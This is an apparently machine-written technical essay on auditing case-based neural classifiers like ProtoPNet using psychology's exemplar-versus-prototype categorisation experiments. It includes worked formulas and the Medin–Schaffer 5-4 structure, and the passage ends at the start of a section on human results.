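# Using exemplar and prototype experiments to audit case-based neural classifiers

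## Two theories of categories and the networks that classify by cases

A case-based neural classifier is a neural network that labels an input by measuring its similarity to a set of stored cases. Many such networks also show the user a few of those cases as the reason for the label. For instance, a network that identifies birds might label a photograph "red-bellied woodpecker" and show the head of another woodpecker from its training photographs. Engineers propose these classifiers for settings such as medical imaging, where a doctor wants to know the reason for a label. Somebody has to check that the network actually classifies by comparing inputs with the displayed cases, because otherwise they are not a good explanation.

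Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1960s. A person who sorts a new item into a category might compare it with individual remembered members of the category (exemplars) or with a summary of the category, usually the average of its members (an abstract prototype). Because nobody can observe directly which comparison a person makes, psychologists built experiments in which the two lead to different choices. An auditor can run much the same experiments on a network, and can also change a stored case to see whether the decisions change, which is impossible with people.

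### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

For a long time, philosophers defined a category by a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the word "game" as a counterexample, since card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature. If people sort by resemblance instead, how they classify a new item depends on what they compare it with.

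On the prototype view, a person who meets enough members of a category forms an impression of its centre and judges new items by their distance from it. Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the genesis of abstract ideas*, taught people to sort patterns that were distortions of an original they had not seen. Afterwards people classified the original more easily than control patterns from the same category. Stephen Reed formalised the idea in 1972 with a rule that measures an item's distance from each category's prototype, dimension by dimension, and chooses the category whose prototype is closest. Eleanor Rosch extended the evidence to everyday categories. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found that the members people rate as most typical share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. But Rosch warned that her principles were not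 a model of how people categorise. A robin can be a better example of a bird than a penguin even if nobody stores an average bird in memory.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people can classify items without storing an average. On this exemplar view, a new item calls up similar remembered items, and their labels determine the response. The theory can also explain Posner and Keele's result, which looks like direct evidence of a stored centre. The central pattern usually resembles more members of its category than any other pattern does, and seldom resembles a member of the rival category, so people who remember only examples will favour it too. Over several days, people's accuracy falls more on the old training items than on the prototype, which earlier writers took to mean that the average outlives the examples. Medin and Schaffer derived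 the same pattern by letting the remembered examples grow more confusable with time. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, their theory accounted for people's choices better than its rivals. In the 1980s, Robert Nosofsky extended it into the generalized context model, which is still the standard exemplar model.

Which theory fits people better depends on the categories and on the amount of training. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) fitted prototype and exemplar models to the responses of students who were learning to sort six-letter nonsense words. When the categories were large and well separated, the prototype model fit better at first, and the exemplar model caught up or overtook it with practice. When the categories were small and poorly separated, the exemplar model fit better even early on. There is therefore little reason to expect one theory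 to fit all networks.

### The two standard models, step by step

Both theories have a standard mathematical form, and the forms can share every step except the choice of what to compare with. Describe each item by its values on a number of dimensions, such as colour, shape and size. The distance between item *i* and a remembered item *j* is a weighted sum of their differences:

$$d_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

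Here $x_{ik}$ is the value of item *i* on dimension *k*, and the weight $w_k$ is the share of attention that the dimension receives. An exponential then turns distance into similarity:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

The number *c* is the sensitivity. When it is large, similarity falls off steeply and only very close items count; when it is small, even distant items count for something. In the exemplar model one adds up the similarities to all the members of each category, and a choice rule divides one category's total by the grand total:

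$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} s_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in A} s_{ij} + \sum_{j \in B} s_{ij}}$$

The prototype model replaces each sum with a single term, the similarity of the item to that category's prototype, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

A small example from Medin and Schaffer separates the two theories. Each item has four yes-or-no features, written as ones and zeros. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The new item to classify is 0101. If the four features have equal weight and the sensitivity is about 4.8, items that differ on one feature have a similarity of 0.30, items that differ on two have 0.09, and items that differ on three have 0.027.

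The new item has similarities of 0.09, 0.027 and 0.30 to the three members of A, a total of 0.417. It differs from every member of B in two features, which makes three times 0.09, or 0.27. The exemplar model therefore answers A with probability 0.417 / 0.687, or 61 per cent. For the prototype model, take the commonest value of each feature in each category. The prototypes are 1111 for A and 0000 for B, the new item differs from both in two features, and the result is a tie. (Averages in place of commonest values also give a tie.) The same arithmetic for three of the training items shows a much larger gap:

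| Item | Status | Exemplar model: chance of answering A | Prototype model: chance of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | trained as A | 88% | 99% |
| 1110 | trained as A | 79% | 92% |
| 0001 | trained as A | 62% | 8% |
| 0101 | new | 61% | 50% |

The item 0001 belongs to A but looks like a member of B. An exemplar memory stores the item itself, and the perfect match with that stored copy outweighs the item's resemblance to two members of B. A prototype memory keeps only a summary of each category, so it has no record of this exception.

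The parameters matter as much as the theory. If sensitivity is raised until one mismatch leaves a similarity of only 0.10, the exemplar model's probability of answering A for 0101 rises from 61 to 79 per cent, because the single nearest exemplar, 0001, dominates. If sensitivity is lowered until one mismatch leaves 0.60, the probability falls to 52 per cent. Attention weights can also make the two models harder to tell apart. Raising the combined weight of the second and fourth features from 50 to 54.5 per cent makes a prototype model answer A for 0101 exactly as often as the exemplar model does. But if those two features share their weight equally, and the other two do the same, the prototype model still answers A for the trained exception 0001 only about 10 per cent of the time, so the models match on 0101 but not on 0001.

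The exponential also turns a sum of differences into a product, so each mismatch in the example multiplies similarity by 0.30. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that this reproduces the multiplicative rule in Medin and Schaffer's original theory, under which two items are very similar only if they agree on everything that receives attention. Medin and Schaffer's illustration is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many respects but which nobody classes as one. Smith and Minda's basic prototype model instead adds up the weights of the features that match the prototype. For 0001 it would give 25 per cent, where the exponential version gives 8 per cent. Anyone who reports that "the prototype model" fits or fails therefore has to state which version they tested.

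### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, in *This Looks Like That*. Most later designs descend from it. An earlier case-based network compared whole images with its prototypes and needed a decoder, a component that turns vectors back into pictures, but the decoder's pictures were unrealistic for natural photographs. ProtoPNet instead compares parts of images and takes its pictures from the training set. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. Newer networks have replaced many of its components, but ProtoPNet is still the clearest example of how the components fit together.

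The feature extractor is an ordinary convolutional network. It converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128 to 512 numbers that describe the features detected around that position. These vectors are coordinates in the network's feature space, and they have the same role as colour, shape and size in the psychological models.

The next layer holds the stored prototypes: ten vectors for each species, 2,000 in all, each of the same length as a patch vector. The network measures the squared distance $d^2$ from a stored prototype to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity score,

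$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the stored prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Worked backwards, those scores mean squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

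The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each stored prototype, so a wing that matches well counts in full wherever it appears in the picture. A linear layer then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing against two of that species' prototypes, and both scores went into the species' total. Finally, a softmax turns the totals into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each species' total by the sum of the exponentials for all species.

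That division has the same form as the psychologists' choice rule, but the evidence is combined differently. The exemplar model adds similarities, so one excellent match can be enough to favor a category. ProtoPNet adds logarithms, which the exponential turns into a product, so a species does best when many of its ten prototypes match some part of the picture fairly well. The exemplar model multiplies in this way across the features of a single remembered item. The ten prototypes of a species therefore work more like ten features of one bird than like ten remembered birds, and an auditor who fits the generalized context model to a ProtoPNet should not expect the two to correspond term by term.

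Training has three stages. The first trains the extractor and the prototypes together. The training objective penalises wrong labels and has two further terms. The cluster cost draws at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's species, and the separation cost pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. During this stage, the weight from a prototype to its own species stays at 1 and the weight to every other species stays at −0.5.

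Projection then replaces each stored prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from any training image of the same species, so every prototype becomes an exact copy of something the extractor computed from one real photograph. Chen and colleagues proved that, if no prototype moves far and some further assumptions hold, the correct species' score falls by at most $m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where *m* is the number of prototypes per species and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a prototype may move. No other species' score rises by more than that, so the predicted species stays the same if it leads by twice that amount. With ten prototypes per species, however, the limit never drops below 10 log 2, about 6.9. The guarantee therefore covers only photographs in which the leading species is ahead by about 14 points, and for the others one has to measure accuracy before and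 after projection.

In the last stage of training, the extractor and prototypes stay fixed while the weights of the linear layer adjust, and a penalty pulls negative weights towards zero. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such networks, describes these weights as constrained to be positive. That description fits some of ProtoPNet's successors better than the original, in which negative weights can remain despite the penalty. If one does, the network may classify a bird as a woodpecker partly because it does not look like a jay, and a display that shows only woodpecker parts omits that reason.

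To show a user a stored prototype, the software returns to the photograph it came from, enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, and cuts out the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5 per cent of values. This rectangle, the displayed case, shows where the match was strongest, but several researchers doubt that it shows what the vector encodes. The design loses little accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared six ProtoPNets with plain networks built on the same extractors; the largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two ProtoPNets did slightly better than their plain counterparts.

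### Other networks that classify by cases

PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, *PIP-Net*, 2023) has no projection step because it has no separate prototype vectors to project. Each channel of the extractor's last layer serves as a prototype, according to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024). The channels compete at every position in the image, the network keeps each channel's strongest response, and the class weights cannot be negative. A version for chest X-rays in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) had 768 such channels.

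*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which keeps projection but replaces the convolutional extractor with a vision transformer. Each prototype consists of several small pieces that can shift relative to one another to follow the shape of the object.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. The exemplar model becomes this classifier as its sensitivity grows without limit. Developers often remove some of the stored examples, and the method they use determines which kinds remain. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) compares two old methods. "Condensing" tends to keep borderline items and exceptions, while "error editing" tends to remove them and keep items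 from deep inside each class.

A class-mean classifier averages the feature vectors of each class's training examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. It applies Reed's 1972 rule in a network's feature space. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) explains in statistical terms how prototype models differ from exemplar models. A prototype model assumes that each category has a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, and estimates its centre, whereas an exemplar model assumes no shape and estimates the category directly from its examples.

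### What "prototype" means in each field

"Prototype" changed its meaning when machine learning adopted it from psychology. For Posner, Keele and Reed, a prototype was the centre of a category and did not have to match anything a person had seen. In ProtoPNet, a stored prototype is one of ten vectors for a class, represents part of a bird, and comes from one photograph. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes it as "the nearest patch of a training image". A psychologist would call that an exemplar, though of a part such as a wing or a head. Elhadri and colleagues reserve "prototype" for whole objects and "part-prototype" for pieces of them, but then use "prototype" for both, as most of the literature does.

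ProtoPNet's training retains something of the older meaning of "prototype." The point with the smallest average squared distance to a group of patches is their mean, so the cluster cost alone would turn each prototype into the average of the patches closest to it. The other terms in the training objective pull it away from that average, and projection then replaces it with a real patch nearby. Each prototype is therefore a single stored part that probably lies near the middle of a group of similar parts. Some psychologists would accept this as a prototype. Zubek and Kuncheva note that formal versions of prototype theory may use the most central member of the category. They also argue that prototype and exemplar theories differ mathematically only in how many points represent a category. By that account, ProtoPNet, with ten points per class, would fall between the extremes, as some psychological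 models do.

The small example above shows why the origin of a stored vector cannot tell us whether a network behaves like an exemplar model or a prototype model. Its two prototypes, 1111 and 0000, are also training items. A network that stored only copies of those two items would hold two exemplars but give the prototype model's answers every time.

Leaving out projection brings a network closer to the older meaning of "prototype". Ma and colleagues report that ProtoPFormer, another transformer design, omits the step because it lowered accuracy. They suspect that the model's prototypes lay too far from any real patch, and they object that a vector with no training patch behind it has no clear interpretation. This is a serious problem for the display, since the nearest picture may look little like the prototype. It matters less for classifying by an average, which was never supposed to match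 a real case. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model that does learn summaries. Its 500 adjustable prototypes, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, came out as blurred digits that sat among the clusters of real ones.

### Where the field stands

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, call networks of the ProtoPNet type the dominant choice for computer vision that users can inspect. Elhadri and colleagues, however, conclude that these networks have yet to compete with methods that explain an ordinary network after training. They began with 1,395 papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite ProtoPNet and kept the 53 that dealt with part-prototype networks and appeared at leading venues. Of these, 42 concern images and only two concern text. The yearly count rose until 2023, then fell in 2024 and 2025. Part of the drop may come from how they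 searched, but they also suggest that hard open problems have slowed the work.

The main problem on their list is that networks learn too many prototypes, near-duplicates, or prototypes that respond to the background. A similarity score also doesn't show whether the match rests on colour, shape or texture, so two patches can look alike to a user for quite different reasons from those that produced the network's score. Researchers have no standard way to evaluate any of this. Of the 53 papers, 45 propose methods, five are surveys and three are analyses, but the search left out workshops and will have missed some of the critical work.

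## What "it classifies by prototypes" claims, and what behaviour alone cannot settle

Since the field has no standard evaluation, an auditor must first work out what a network's explanation means. A plausible explanation from a person or a network can be wrong about how the label was produced. *Abstraction and context in concept representation* (Hampton, 2003) describes an experiment in which Lee Brooks and colleagues had doctors study named slides of skin disorders and then diagnose new ones. The doctors had learned abstract diagnostic rules, but their diagnoses were biased towards similar cases they had recently seen. If asked how they reached a diagnosis, they would probably have recited the rules. A case-based network carries the opposite risk, because it shows the user cases when something else may have produced the label.

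### From an explanation to rival hypotheses

"It classifies by prototypes" is too loose to test. Wills and Pothos (2012), in *On the adequacy of current empirical evaluations of formal models of categorization*, require a formal model to be so explicit that a computer program could work out its output without further human help. For a network, that means stating what it compares the input with, in which feature space, how similarity falls with distance, and how the similarities become a label. Once an auditor fills in those blanks, the explanation becomes one hypothesis among at least five:

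| Hypothesis | What decides the label | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prototypes as shown | How well parts of the photograph match the parts in the displayed cases | Changing what the prototypes encode does not move the labels in the predicted direction |
| All training examples | Summed similarity to every training photograph, stored or not | An odd training photograph gets its correct label no more often than an equally odd new one |
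| Class averages | Which class has the nearest average in feature space | The network often chooses a class whose average is not the nearest |
| A rule on one feature | Whether one feature, such as red on the head, is present | The label changes while that feature stays the same |
| Arbitrary features | Whatever weights the last layer has learned; almost any other vectors would have served | Random vectors give much lower accuracy, even after the last layer is retrained |

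ProtoPNet stores neither its whole training set nor its class averages, so the second and third hypotheses concern what the network behaves like, and either could be true alongside the first. If a species' ten prototypes lie around the average of its photographs, the network may give nearly the same labels as a comparison with averages. The first and fourth hypotheses can also overlap. A stored prototype copied from a woodpecker's head might encode little except redness, in which case the network does compare the photograph with a stored head, but almost entirely by colour.

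A rule and a similarity comparison differ most clearly far from the training items. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with lines that vary in length and slope. A person learns to press one button for short, steep lines and another for long, shallow ones, then sees lines that are shorter and steeper, or longer and shallower, than any before. A rule still applies to these new lines. Casale and colleagues (2012) found that people could apply what they had learned to items outside the trained range when the task had an easily stated rule, but not when it had none. The corresponding test for a network would be to show it a bird with a far redder head than any in the training set.

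Zubek and Kuncheva point out that machine-learning researchers train a model to predict the correct categories, whereas psychologists fit a model to the answers people gave, right or wrong. An audit needs to do what the psychologists do and fit each hypothesis to the network's actual answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 95 per cent of the test photographs must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, however differently they work, so high agreement with a class-average classifier is weak evidence that a network uses averages. The photographs that the network gets wrong are more informative, because rival hypotheses predict different mistakes.

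A network may not classify every category in the same way. The philosopher Machery argues that people typically have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a body of causal knowledge for the same category, and that they often use these in separate processes. If he is right, he says, an effect that only the exemplar theory explains is not necessarily evidence against the prototype theory. A network trained on 200 bird species could also follow a colour rule for cardinals but compare several parts for sparrows, so it makes sense to test the hypotheses on each class before averaging the results.

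### Three senses of "the prototypes are used"

Developers and auditors can agree that a network "uses its prototypes" and still mean different things. In the weakest sense, the phrase means only that the computation passes through the prototypes. This is true of ProtoPNet because its last layer receives only the prototype scores, and it would still be true if someone replaced the prototypes with random vectors.

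Random vectors could even work well as prototypes. Suppose the scores are squared distances and the last layer gives them weights that add up to zero. The squared terms in the input then cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. In a plane, any three prototypes that do not lie on one line can produce every straight boundary this way, if the last layer can add a constant of its own. In 128 dimensions it takes 129 prototypes, and ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000. This algebra does not apply exactly to ProtoPNet, because it takes a logarithm and picks the best patch, but the arbitrary-features hypothesis is a serious one for any network with so many prototypes and a trained last layer.

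A stronger sense is content dependence, meaning that changing what a stored prototype encodes changes decisions in the predicted way. If an auditor replaces the vector for a woodpecker's head with one for a jay's head, photographs with jay-like heads should gain points for "woodpecker" and photographs with woodpecker-like heads should lose some. A drop in accuracy after scrambling the prototypes confirms only that the computation passes through them. Scrambling will usually lower accuracy even in a network that treats the prototypes as arbitrary features, because the last layer learned its weights for the old scores.

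The third sense is that the displayed picture shows what the prototype's vector encodes. A user who sees a woodpecker's head assumes that the vector encodes something about that head, probably something a person would notice, but it might respond to the bark behind the bird. A network can have content dependence and still display misleading pictures. In an extreme case, researchers built a bird classifier that displays cars. Conversely, a picture can faithfully represent a prototype but have almost nothing to do with the label, because the prototype's weight in the last layer is close to zero.

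Only the first sense follows from the architecture. The other two need evidence, and the natural place to look for it is in the network's answers, just as psychologists looked at people's answers.

### Why behaviour underdetermines storage

Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that behaviour cannot distinguish exemplar memory from abstraction as general classes of theory. A person who remembers every example can work out an average when a question comes up, and a stored summary can include the spread of each feature and the features that tend to occur together, until it contains nearly everything the examples did. Behaviour depends on both the stored information and the process that uses it, so a theorist can make up for a change in one by adjusting the other. John Anderson had made the same point in 1978 about mental representations in general.

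In some cases, a difference in how two classifiers compare items exactly offsets a difference in what they store. Suppose a classifier stores every training example and compares classes by the average squared distance from the new item to their members. That average equals the squared distance to the class mean plus the variance of the class. For example, if a class has members at 1 and 5 and the new item is at 4, the squared distances are 9 and 1, which average 5. The class mean is 3, so its squared distance from the item is 1, and adding the variance of 4 also gives 5. A second classifier that stored only the mean and variance of each class could therefore give identical answers for every possible item, even if the first stored a thousand photographs per class.

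This works because the average squared distance from an item to a set of exemplars equals its squared distance to their mean, plus a constant. The equivalence fails in the generalized context model, where similarity falls exponentially with distance, so one near neighbour can outweigh many distant ones. Machery observes that prototype theorists usually assume a linear measure of similarity and exemplar theorists a non-linear one. An experiment that favours "the exemplar theory" may therefore support the non-linear measure but provide little evidence about whether exemplars or prototypes are stored.

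A memory that stores only examples can also produce a summary of them. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, simulated a memory that stores only a separate trace of each experience. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the model retrieves the sum of what they contain. When cued with a category's name, it returns an abstracted prototype. Roughly, the traces that contain the name all respond, their peculiarities tend to cancel, and their common features add up. Producing a typical bird on demand therefore does not prove that a person or an image-generating network stores one.

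Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995), in *Categorization as probability density estimation*, gave the argument a statistical form. A probability density describes how common the members of a category are at each point in the feature space, and an ideal classifier would compare the densities of the rival categories at the new item. They showed that prototype models and most popular exemplar models both estimate this density, but only the prototype models assume its shape. The exemplar models put a small bump of similarity on every example and add up the bumps, a method statisticians also use. When both estimators are consistent, meaning they approach the true density as examples accumulate, the two classifiers end up agreeing.

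Exemplar and prototype models can give identical answers when categories and similarity both follow bell curves. Suppose two equally large categories are bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and similarity also falls off as a bell curve, of width $h$. Psychologists sometimes prefer this shape to the exponential when items are easily confused, as Wills and Pothos note. With very many examples, the exemplar model's summed similarity to a category becomes a bell curve around the category's mean, with variance $\sigma^2 + h^2$. A prototype model whose similarity curve has that same variance computes exactly this function. For instance, if the means are 2 for A and 0 for B, and $\sigma$ and $h$ are both 1, both models answer A for an item at 1.5 with probability 62 per cent. They also agree exactly at every other point, so no transfer item can separate them,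 even one chosen with full knowledge of both models.

Trained networks may come close to this situation. ProtoPNet's cluster cost gathers patches into groups. The tighter the groups, the less it matters whether one compares an input with all the members of a group or with its centre, and when all members coincide, the two comparisons are the same.

Taylor and colleagues began collaborating to decide whether people generalise from summaries or from separate memories. They ended up agreeing that both accounts are probably valid, and they warn against equating successful generalisation with any one mechanism. The warning also applies to networks, since a high score on new photographs is compatible with all five hypotheses in the table.

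### What constrained models can still predict

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between broad families of theory whose members may pair any stored representation with any process. But particular models make different predictions once a theorist fixes the process and limits the parameters.

The six training items from the example of Medin and Schaffer show this. Here, a prototype model with one prototype per category amounts to a rule that adds up the weights of the features present and classifies an item as A if the total is above some threshold, whatever the model's attention weights. Adding the third feature to 1100, which is a B, gives 1110, which is an A, so that feature's weight must be positive. But adding it to 0001, which is an A, gives 0011, which is a B, so the same weight must also be negative. No model of this kind can therefore favour the right category for all six items. The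 exemplar model, with the similarities used earlier, does so.

Correct classification of all six items therefore rules out every model that uses one prototype per category and computes over those four features. A model with two prototypes per category could still account for the result, because one of A's prototypes can sit near 1111 and 1110 and the other on 0001. One prototype per category can also be enough if a network's extractor converts the four inputs into new coordinates in which A and B form compact groups, since an average in those coordinates can sort all six items correctly. The answer can depend on the layer, so a claim about how a network classifies is incomplete unless it specifies where the auditor measured distance.

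Extra parameters blur even specific models. Wills and Pothos describe an exponent, $\gamma$, that theorists later added to the exemplar model because people often answer more decisively than the original formula allows:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{S_A^{\gamma} + S_B^{\gamma}}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the summed similarities to the members of A and B. For the new item 0101 these were 0.417 and 0.27, and the original formula gave 61 per cent. Setting $\gamma$ to 3 raises that to 79 per cent, the same as the steeper sensitivity gave earlier, when one mismatch reduced similarity to 0.10. For the trained exception 0001 the two settings give 82 and 83 per cent, a difference that would take thousands of human responses to detect. The parameter $\gamma$ gives the exemplar model extra flexibility to fit the data, but it adds none to a prototype model with one prototype per category and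 exponential similarity, because there it only multiplies the sensitivity.

For this reason Wills and Pothos object to the habit of refitting arbitrarily variable parameters to every data set. They recommend comparing models that differ in a single theoretically interesting respect, as the two standard models do. In *On the falsifiability of prototype and exemplar models*, Vanpaemel (2009) asked which experiments could count against either model. He examined a wide range of category structures and sample sizes from earlier work and proposed new designs in which either model could fail. Auditors can apply the same check before collecting any responses. If a model can reproduce almost any pattern of answers the network could give when its parameters are adjusted, a good fit will mean little.

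In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar observe that tests of the two models have relied almost entirely on artificial categories of simplified stimuli. They study types of rock instead. Bird photographs are more like rocks than like strings of four digits, so the clear contradiction described above will be hard to reproduce in an audit.

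### Different prototypes, identical decisions

Even if an auditor knew for certain that a network stores one prototype per class and compares squared distances, its answers would not reveal where the prototypes are. Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, and the network answers A when the input $(x, y)$ is closer to A's prototype than to B's. Put A's prototype at $(2,0)$ and B's at $(0,0)$. The network answers A when

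$$\left[x^2 + y^2\right] - \left[(x-2)^2 + y^2\right] = 4x - 4 > 0,$$

that is, when $x$ is greater than 1. Now move the prototypes to $(2,5)$ and $(0,5)$. The condition becomes

$$\left[x^2 + (y-5)^2\right] - \left[(x-2)^2 + (y-5)^2\right] = 4x - 4 > 0.$$

The terms in $y$ cancel and the rule is the same. In general, for prototypes $a$ and $b$, the difference between the two squared distances is

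$$\lVert x-b\rVert^2 - \lVert x-a\rVert^2 = 2x\cdot(a-b) + \lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ now stands for the whole input vector. Adding the same vector $v$ to both prototypes leaves the first term alone and changes the rest by $2v\cdot(b-a)$, which is zero whenever $v$ is at right angles to the difference between the prototypes. The network's confidence stays the same too if it depends only on this difference, as it does when a softmax takes the negative squared distances as its scores.

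The two networks can still look quite different to a user. Suppose $x$ is the length of the bill and $y$ is the amount of green in the background. The first network would display birds against bare sky and the second would display birds in dense foliage, although both sort by bill length alone. A user of the second might reasonably but wrongly conclude that foliage matters. If the last layer can add a constant, even more sets of prototypes can produce the same rule. For example, prototypes at $(7,1)$ and $(5,1)$ give $4x - 24$, and adding a constant of 20 restores the original rule.

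The result does not hold exactly for ProtoPNet, whose similarity score is a logarithm that rises steeply near a perfect match and flattens at larger distances. Suppose the input is at $(1.5, 0)$, $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, and each class's total is the score of its one prototype. With A's prototype at $(2,0)$ and the other class's at $(0,0)$, the softmax gives A a probability of 78 per cent. After the prototypes shift to $(2,5)$ and $(0,5)$, that probability falls to barely over 50 per cent. The predicted label is still A because a shorter distance still means a higher score.

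With several prototypes per class, shifting all the prototypes together can change even the label. Suppose class A has prototypes at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$, class B has prototypes at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, and the input is at $(0,0)$. A wins by 9.22 to 0.45 because one of its prototypes matches the input exactly. If all four prototypes move up by 5, B wins by 0.068 to 0.047. Projection restricts such shifts further, since every stored prototype has to coincide with a real patch. ProtoPNet's behaviour therefore constrains its prototypes more tightly than the simple case suggests, but an auditor doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone to locate them.

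### What an auditor has that psychologists lacked

Psychologists have to estimate the feature space. Wills and Pothos describe the usual method, which places items on a map according to how often people confuse them or how similar people rate them in pairs. An auditor can read any photograph's coordinates directly from the network, but they are unlabelled. A psychologist who varies a shape's size and colour knows what the two dimensions are, while the auditor has at least 128 numbers per patch and has to find out what each direction responds to.

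Auditors can also read the stored vectors and the weights of the last layer. This settles the question in the example of the bill and the foliage. The squared distance from an input at $(2,0)$ to A's prototype is 0 in the first network and 25 in the second.

A trained network with fixed weights can be tested practically without limit, because it does not tire or learn from the test. It can give a probability for each of a hundred thousand altered photographs. By contrast, Zubek and Kuncheva describe a set of nine training items that people find very hard to learn, which psychologists have used in more than 30 experiments. In one of those experiments, only 36 of 96 participants managed a single error-free run in 32 passes through the items. Some human evidence has no counterpart in a network, though. Machery suggests looking for slower and less consistent answers when two mental processes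 conflict, but a ProtoPNet performs the same computation on every photograph and gives the same photograph the same answer each time.

The largest advantage is being able to edit the network. Suppose we move A's prototype to $(2,5)$ in both of the networks whose answers were identical, and leave B's alone. The second network does not change, because its A prototype was already there. The first network's rule becomes $4x + 10y - 29 > 0$, and an input at $(3,0)$ switches from A to B.

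## Testing with new items on which the theories disagree

Before editing a network, an auditor can test it from the outside with the psychologists' main method, the transfer test. The experimenter chooses the categories, trains people on some of the possible items, and then shows them new ones without telling them whether their answers are right. The answers help decide between the exemplar and prototype theories only when the two predict different answers, and for most items they predict the same one. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested both theories on everyday objects, using representations taken from language models. Comparing each object with category prototypes gave the right category 90.87 per cent of the time, and comparing it with stored examples, 87.46 per cent. Two methods this accurate must agree on most objects, so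 the experimenter has to construct items on which they disagree.

### The 5-4 structure

Medin and Schaffer designed the best-known categories for this purpose. As in the earlier example, each item has four two-valued features, so there are 16 possible items. Five belong to category A and four to category B, hence the name "5-4". The other seven are transfer items. The table shows what each model predicts if every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.30 and the prototypes are 1111 and 0000. The last column shows how often people answered A after training on cards with geometric forms that varied in colour, shape, size and number.

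| Item | Status | Exemplar model: chance of answering A | Prototype model: chance of answering A | People who answered A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: 1110 | trained as A | 71% | 92% | 78% |
| A2: 1010 | trained as A | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| A3: 1011 | trained as A | 90% | 92% | 81% |
| A4: 1101 | trained as A | 74% | 92% | 88% |
| A5: 0111 | trained as A | 74% | 92% | 81% |
| B1: 1100 | trained as B | 38% | 50% | 16% |
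| B2: 0110 | trained as B | 38% | 50% | 16% |
| B3: 0001 | trained as B | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| B4: 0000 | trained as B | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| 1001 | new | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 1000 | new | 45% | 8% | 31% |
| 1111 | new | 86% | 99% | 94% |
| 0010 | new | 45% | 8% | 34% |
| 0101 | new | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 0011 | new | 60% | 50% | 62% |
| 0100 | new | 24% | 8% | 16% |

The most important comparison is between A1 and A2, which the two models rank in opposite orders. A1 differs from the prototype 1111 in one feature and from 0000 in three, so the prototype model predicts A with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.027), or 92 per cent. A2 differs from both prototypes in two features, which gives 50 per cent. The exemplar model ranks A2 higher because of each item's neighbours. A1 is one feature away from A2, B1 and B2. Its summed similarity is 1.57 to category A and 0.635 to category B, which gives 71 per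 cent. A2 is one feature away from A1 and A3 and at least two away from every member of B. Its sums are 1.654 and 0.297, which gives 85 per cent.

No choice of attention weights can bring A2 closer to the prototype than A1 is, because the two items differ only in the second feature, where A1 has the prototype's value and A2 does not. The exemplar model's prediction depends more on its parameters. With equal weights, it favours A2 as long as one mismatch reduces similarity to below about 0.83. When similarity falls off very steeply, however, the predicted probability of correct classification approaches 100 per cent for both items and the gap disappears.

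The size of the gap also depends on how one defines the prototype. The members of B split evenly on the second feature, so 0100 would be as good a prototype for B as 0000, and with 0100 the prototype model predicts a tie between A1 and A2. If the prototypes are averages, as in a class-mean classifier, the model gives A1 74 per cent and A2 69 per cent. An auditor testing for class averages should therefore expect A1 to score a few points higher than A2, not the 42 points higher of the textbook version.

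### What people did

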